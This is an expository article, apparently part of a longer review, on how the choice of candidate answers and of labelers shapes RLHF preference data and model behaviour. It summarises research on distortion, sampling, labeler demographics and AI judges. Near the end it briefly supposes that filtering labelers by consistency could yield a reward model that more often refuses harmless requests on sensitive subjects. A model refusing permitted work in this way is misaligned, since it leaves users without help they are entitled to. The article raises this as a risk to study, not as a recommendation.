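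Nearly every comparison that involves a or b is against c. Both usually lose, but b loses slightly less often because the minority strongly prefers it. So b gets a higher reward than a, although a's average utility is four times b's. This matters only because the policy cannot move to c, the best answer. The reference policy almost never gives c, and the KL limit is too tight to change that. The limit does let the policy move freely between a and b, so training puts almost all the probability on b. At β = 10, with a minority of 0.03% and c about 22,000 times as common among the candidates as a or b, the loss grows to a factor of about 330.

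The construction needs a huge mismatch between the candidates and the reference policy. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the candidates come from the reference policy itself. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues answered this question in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026) for a version of RLHF that clips extreme rewards. In a representative range of penalty strengths, this method's distortion grows roughly as β · B, where B bounds the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's share of the candidates and its share in the reference policy. When the two distributions match, distortion is of order β, the best possible up to a constant. Because B is logarithmic, the loss stays "relatively moderate" unless the mismatch is extreme.

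This is a reason to sample candidates from the model itself. But distortion compares the trained policy only with policies near the reference, so an answer that the reference policy almost never gives has little effect on it. A policy could have nearly optimal distortion and still serve the grieving user who wants a religious reply badly.

Negatively correlated sampling makes those answers available, but it departs from the matched case. It also makes the answers in a set depend on one another, and Gölz and colleagues prove, using specially built cases, that RLHF's distortion can then be unbounded. Zhang and colleagues' training experiments don't show whether this happens in practice, because a single judge with one value in mind made all the choices.

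Nash learning is much less sensitive to the mix. How often a pair appears affects how precisely its win rate is estimated but not the win rate itself, so in the earlier example Nash learning would pick answer a under either mix. It still cannot learn about answers that nobody sampled, and Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can affect its result too.

Nash learning's guarantee also covers only the average user. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, tested Nash learning on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. In the worst-served of six overlapping groups, it had an average distortion of 1.28, which was worse than the 1.12 from serving coffees at random. Their own method, which can serve different groups differently, reached 1.08. This method matches Nash learning's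 theoretical bound for every listed group at once, but it has to know which groups each user belongs to.

### Best-of-N and on-policy sampling

Many developers draw N candidates, have a labeler or a model pick the best, and pair it with one of the rest. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, worked out what reward this teaches. They assume that one true ranking exists and that the judge always follows it. In the simplest version, the rejected answer is a fresh sample from the same source. If no single answer is very common, their formula reduces to roughly

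r(y) = (N − 1) · log F(y) + constant

where F(y) is the share of candidates that are no better than y. The ranking comes out right, but the sizes of the gaps depend on the design. Between an answer at the 90th percentile and one at the median, the gap is 0.59 for N = 2 and 4.1 for N = 8. It also widens if the source produces more answers of in-between quality, whatever people think of the two answers themselves. Since RLHF turns gaps into exponential changes in probability, both choices affect how far the policy moves.

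A larger N makes each comparison more informative but leaves middling answers with few comparisons. Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a smaller one when generating answers is the bottleneck.

Developers can also use on-policy sampling, in which each round of comparisons uses answers from the current policy instead of the initial one. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) shows that this helps because a better policy produces candidates closer to the target, which makes the next round more informative. In the paper's model, reaching an error of ε takes on the order of C/ε² comparisons with candidates from the initial policy alone, and C · log(1/ε) with candidates from the current policy, where C measures how poorly early policies cover the target. For ε = 0.01, that is 10,000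 C against 4.6 C, ignoring constants. On-policy DPO also beat DPO with fixed data in the paper's experiments.

The analysis assumes that all labelers share one reward. When they don't, on-policy sampling can entrench an early skew. In the example where group A made up 80% of the pool, the trained policy gave X about 99% of the time. If labelers in the next round see four independent samples from that policy, only about 4% of the sets will contain Y. A corrected labeler pool would then have few chances to express its preference for Y.

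*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) treats the choice of pairs as a problem of experimental design. The ideal pairs depend on the policy that training will eventually produce, which is unknown in advance, so the method uses the reference policy as a stand-in. Brodkey and colleagues' sampling rule keeps rarer answers in the comparisons by drawing one candidate from the current policy and the other uniformly from the remaining answers. With m possible answers, the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows with m − 1, compared with m(m − 1)/2 when every pair is equally likely. However, the rule requires a fixed list of answers, which someone must first write if the request is open-ended.

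## Who judges the answers

Even when the prompts and candidate answers are fixed, the data depends on who compares the answers. Kirk and colleagues point out that most public preference datasets include little information about their labelers, but OpenAI and Anthropic described the people who labeled data for their early assistants in papers from 2022.

### Two early labeler pools

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labeling company Scale AI. Ouyang and colleagues wanted people who would notice harmful output and be sensitive to the preferences of different groups. They could not legally hire by demographic criteria, so they had each candidate flag sensitive text, rank answers by quality, write replies to delicate requests, and name the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. On the first two tasks,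 the researchers looked for at least 75% agreement with their own judgements, but did not apply this cutoff strictly.

Casper and colleagues describe the resulting pool as roughly half Filipino and Bangladeshi, and roughly half aged 25 to 34. These figures come from a voluntary survey that only 19 labelers answered, so each "half" is eight or nine people. Of the respondents, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Nearly half (47%) were aged 25 to 34, and 89% had a university degree. The pool clearly did not match the American public, but its exact makeup is unknown.

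Screening can skew a pool even if its demographics match the public's. Suppose half of the public prefers answer X and half prefers Y, with the same split in every age group, ethnic group and country. If the researchers prefer X, candidates who share their view might pass the screening 90% of the time, and the others 60%. The pool then prefers X by 60 to 40, although its demographics are unchanged. At λ = 0.1, with a reference policy that gives each answer half the time, the trained policy gives X 98% of the time.

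Ouyang and colleagues had a second group of labelers judge InstructGPT's answers to check whether the model had merely learned the quirks of the original labelers. The second group came from the same vendors but had not gone through the screening or produced any training data. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original labelers did. The researchers also split the original labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices of labelers they had been trained on and 69.6% of the choices of the group left out.

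The reward models had evidently learned preferences the labelers shared. But both tests used workers from the same vendors, so they could not show whether those workers differed from the public. GPT-3 was also so much weaker than InstructGPT that people with quite different values could agree InstructGPT was better.

Anthropic relied mainly on US-based workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. It chose them by the quality and variety of their conversations, not by how often they agreed with its researchers. That agreement was only about 63%. Anthropic had also tried workers from other countries but judged their data to be worse from spot checks, not a systematic study. According to Casper and colleagues, 68% of the people Anthropic hired were White, compared with 82% of the initial pool. Choosing workers by their conversations avoids selecting directly for the researchers' opinions, but people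 who write well in English may still differ from the public in other ways.

### Opinion shifts after feedback training

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They compared the probabilities that each model gave to the answer options with the answers of 60 American demographic groups. For a question with N ordered options, the match is

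1 − W / (N − 1)

where W, the Wasserstein distance, is the average number of steps along the scale by which one set of answers must move to become the other. A score of 1 means identical opinions. Averaged over all questions, the scores of two pairs of models were:

| Model | Conservatives | Moderates | Liberals |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI davinci (base model) | 0.773 | 0.792 | 0.774 |
| OpenAI text-davinci-003 (feedback-tuned) | 0.683 | 0.705 | 0.721 |
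| AI21 j1-grande (base model) | 0.800 | 0.810 | 0.786 |
| AI21 j1-grande-v2-beta (feedback-tuned) | 0.780 | 0.804 | 0.788 |

In both pairs, the tuned model was closer to liberals than to conservatives, while the base model was barely closer or not closer at all. Tuned models also moved towards the opinions of educated and wealthy people. OpenAI's model became a worse match for all three groups in the table, but its match with liberals fell least. One reason is that it tended to give a single group's dominant view almost every time. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%.

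These results are correlational, and the models are now several generations old. Tuned models differ from base models in their prompts and example answers as well as in who judged them. Casper and colleagues wrote that the exact cause of the political shift was unclear, but that OpenAI's screening of labelers for agreement with its researchers had probably created a selection effect. The screening would explain a shift towards the views of educated American liberals better than the labelers' nationalities would. No one has tested this explanation by training the same model with and without the screening.

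### Training on one group's ratings

An experiment can hold the answers fixed and vary only the people who rate them. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. An uncensored 7-billion-parameter model wrote answers to gender-related prompts, and each person rated five answers on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, using a five-point scale.

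Men rated the answers as less toxic than women did. Conservative and Black participants rated them as more emotionally aware than liberal and White participants did. The researchers then used DPO to train seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal numbers of ratings from each group. They also trained models on all participants' toxicity ratings, processed in different ways. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers. The differences below are pooled across the seven models:

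| Comparison | Quality scored | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Female rather than male labelers | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Liberal rather than conservative labelers | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White rather than Black labelers | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Five-point rather than binary scale | Toxicity | −0.044 |
| All ratings rather than the majority vote | Toxicity | −0.084 |

All of these differences are statistically significant. The group effects show that labelers' demographics can change a model's behaviour even when the prompts and answers are identical. But on toxicity, the only quality that can be compared directly in the table, the method of combining ratings had more than twice as much effect as the labelers' gender. Compared with the untrained models, keeping every rating lowered toxicity by 0.242 and using the majority vote by 0.158. Binary ratings lowered it by 0.198.

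Part of this advantage may come from having more data. Each answer had about three raters, so keeping every rating gave the model about three times as many examples as a majority vote. But the amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because averaging the ratings lowered toxicity by 0.229 even though it leaves one label per answer, like a vote. An average keeps some information about how far the minority disagreed, which a majority vote discards. Training only on answers with full agreement lowered toxicity by just 0.039, probably because participants disagreed about roughly 85% of the answers, leaving little data. The binary version also had less data because it left out neutral ratings.

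Members of the same group often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. A few people recruited from a group could therefore easily misrepresent its views.

Using GPT-4o-mini as the judge also makes the results harder to interpret. Its judgments matched those of human experts 85% of the time, but its errors may not be random. Conservative and Black participants had given the original answers higher marks for emotional awareness, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower on it. Stricter ratings may give a model more information about what to avoid, or GPT-4o-mini may rate emotional awareness more like liberal and White participants do. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

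### When a few people choose for everyone

Kirk and colleagues used PRISM's ratings of 21 models to simulate a small group picking one model for everybody. They drew groups of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the census-matched US sample, and groups of 100 containing only men, only White people or only people aged 45 and over. Each group chose the model its members rated highest on average. The researchers then calculated how much the whole sample, and the people outside the group, liked that model. They repeated the draws many times and did the same for the UK.

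Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that the population liked less. Groups drawn from only one part of the population tended to choose models that served people outside the group worse. In the US, for example, groups of 100 men chose models that served the population worse than those chosen by 100 people drawn from the whole population.

However, a group of 100 White people did better for the US population as a whole than a representative group of the same size, but left non-White people worse off. This is probably because White people are a majority of the sample, and 100 of them estimate the majority's preference with less noise than a mixed group does. A developer who judged labeler pools only by average satisfaction would therefore prefer the all-White one.

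No single model could have satisfied everyone, no matter who the labelers were. When US participants chose among up to four models, they picked even the most popular one only 45% of the time it appeared.

Model rankings also varied by region. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants, Llama-7B seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral-7B seven places higher in Africa. Some of this variation is probably due to chance, since random samples of 100 people also produced quite different rankings. The simulation covered only the choice between finished models from 2023, so it shows who gains from a narrow pool of participants but not how large the effect would be after training on their feedback.

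### AI models as labelers

Developers can have a language model compare the answers instead of people, which is much cheaper. How much the latest models rely on this is not public. In Constitutional AI, the developer writes a set of principles and a model judges which answer follows them better. The judgments then depend on the people who wrote the principles and the people whose writing taught the model what words such as "harmful" mean, rather than on a pool of labelers.

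An AI judge applies its instructions more uniformly than a crowd does, but its mistakes are also more uniform. When 40 people label the data, their individual leanings partly cancel out, whereas the leaning of a single model that supplies all the labels affects every comparison. The shift that Santurkar and colleagues measured could pass from a feedback-tuned judge to the model trained on its labels.

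One possible remedy is to tell the judge to answer as a member of an under-represented group. When Santurkar and colleagues tried this with their nine models, using three kinds of instruction, most models moved modestly closer to the named group's opinions, but the groups that had been poorly represented remained so. Newer models may do better, which a developer could check by comparing the judge's choices with those of real members of each group. Kirk and colleagues suggest using PRISM for such calibration.

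Another option is to change who writes the principles. In Collective Constitutional AI, an outside group chosen to be representative selects them, and the model applies them. This makes broad participation practical because the public has to agree on a few principles rather than judge thousands of answers. The model still interprets the principles in each case.

### Whom labelers speak for

Calls for representative labelers assume that labelers should speak for the public. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that developers have treated labelers in three ways, often without saying which. Under the "extension" model, labelers apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. Under the "evidence" model, they provide information about facts or the community's views. Under the "authority" model, their choices count because of who they are, much like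 those of a small legislature.

| Purpose of the labels | Whom to recruit | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgement | People who judge as the designers would | As error |
| Establish facts | People with relevant knowledge | Usually as error |
| Measure the community's views | A representative sample | As part of the result |
| Exercise authority | A random, representative group | By a rule that needs a moral defence, such as majority vote |

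OpenAI's screening makes sense under the extension model, and Ouyang and colleagues wrote openly that they were "aligning to our preferences". Coyne classes Anthropic's early work under the evidence model, since it let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. Coyne thinks complaints that a pool is unrepresentative are misplaced under the extension model. That may be right about the labelers' task, but it only makes clear that the designers are responsible and doesn't make the finished model any fairer to users who disagree with them.

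The purposes can also conflict. Removing labelers who disagree with the designers defeats the aim of learning what the community thinks. A company also misleads people if it presents its labelers as the voice of the public while overruling or dismissing those who dissent. Giving labelers real authority would require the company to accept decisions it dislikes.

Coyne recommends collecting data separately for different qualities. Designers could decide the assistant's tone, people with medical knowledge could check drug doses, and a representative sample could judge what is offensive. Such a sample's judgments could be binding on politically controversial questions. This would cost more, and someone would still have to decide what happens when the qualities conflict.

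If the goal is to capture the public's views, developers can recruit balanced samples, as Community Alignment did, or give more weight to under-represented labelers. As with prompts, weighting reduces the effective sample size. If groups A and B are equally large in the population but 80% of labelers come from A and 20% from B, 1,000 weighted judgements carry about as much information as 640 unweighted ones.

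This works only if the members of group B in the pool resemble the rest of group B. PRISM matched its US and UK samples to the census on age, ethnicity and gender, but the samples still differed somewhat from recent census figures on these traits. Everyone in them was also an English-speaking online worker. Ali and colleagues found low agreement within groups, so matching a few demographic traits leaves much of the variation in opinion uncontrolled.

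### Removing inconsistent labelers

A representative pool of raters is of little use if they have no real opinion about what they are rating. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that raters often lack one. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people often answer questions they have no view on, or form a view on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind.

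One PRISM participant rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, one labeler gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a reactor's safety systems and 0 to an equivalent request worded differently. Across three pairs of prompts that only one researcher had judged equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

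Ghafouri and colleagues then split the PluriHarms labelers at the median by an inconsistency ratio. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each labeler and theme:

inconsistency = variance of the ratings within the theme / expected variance in random sets of the same labeler's ratings

The more consistent half of labelers rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average. The paper reports that removing inconsistent labelers changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. In its appendix's simulation, with five labelers per prompt, 17 verdicts changed when only the more consistent half voted and 11 changed when only the less consistent half did. The appendix does not show how these counts lead to the 18.6% figure. Since using either half alone changed some verdicts, part of the effect may come from close votes that almost any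 change of labelers would flip.

Another problem with the ratio is that prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Suppose Ana rates every prompt about weapons 90 and every prompt about privacy 20. Ben judges each prompt individually, and in both themes he gives 90 to the half that ask for help in hurting someone and 10 to the half that ask for safety advice. Ana's ratio is 0. Ben's is about 1, which Ghafouri and colleagues interpret as a sign of weak or absent preferences, even though Ben follows a clear and arguably better rule.

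Filtering by this ratio could therefore create a new selection bias. It would favour labelers who judge by topic, and in PluriHarms it favoured stricter labelers. A reward model trained on their labels might more often refuse harmless requests that mention a sensitive subject. A demographic audit would probably not detect this selection bias, because age, gender, ethnicity and politics barely predicted a labeler's inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves reward models.

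Showing labelers some of the same items twice is a fairer test, since it compares their judgements only with their own earlier ones. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8% of items, with at least 20 others in between. At 50 cents per judgement, repeating 5% of a 10,000-judgement collection adds $250 to the $5,000 cost. This identifies careless labelers and people without a stable view, but not differences in how labelers understand the task. If one labeler always reads "helpful" as "informative" and another always reads it as "emotionally supportive", both would pass.
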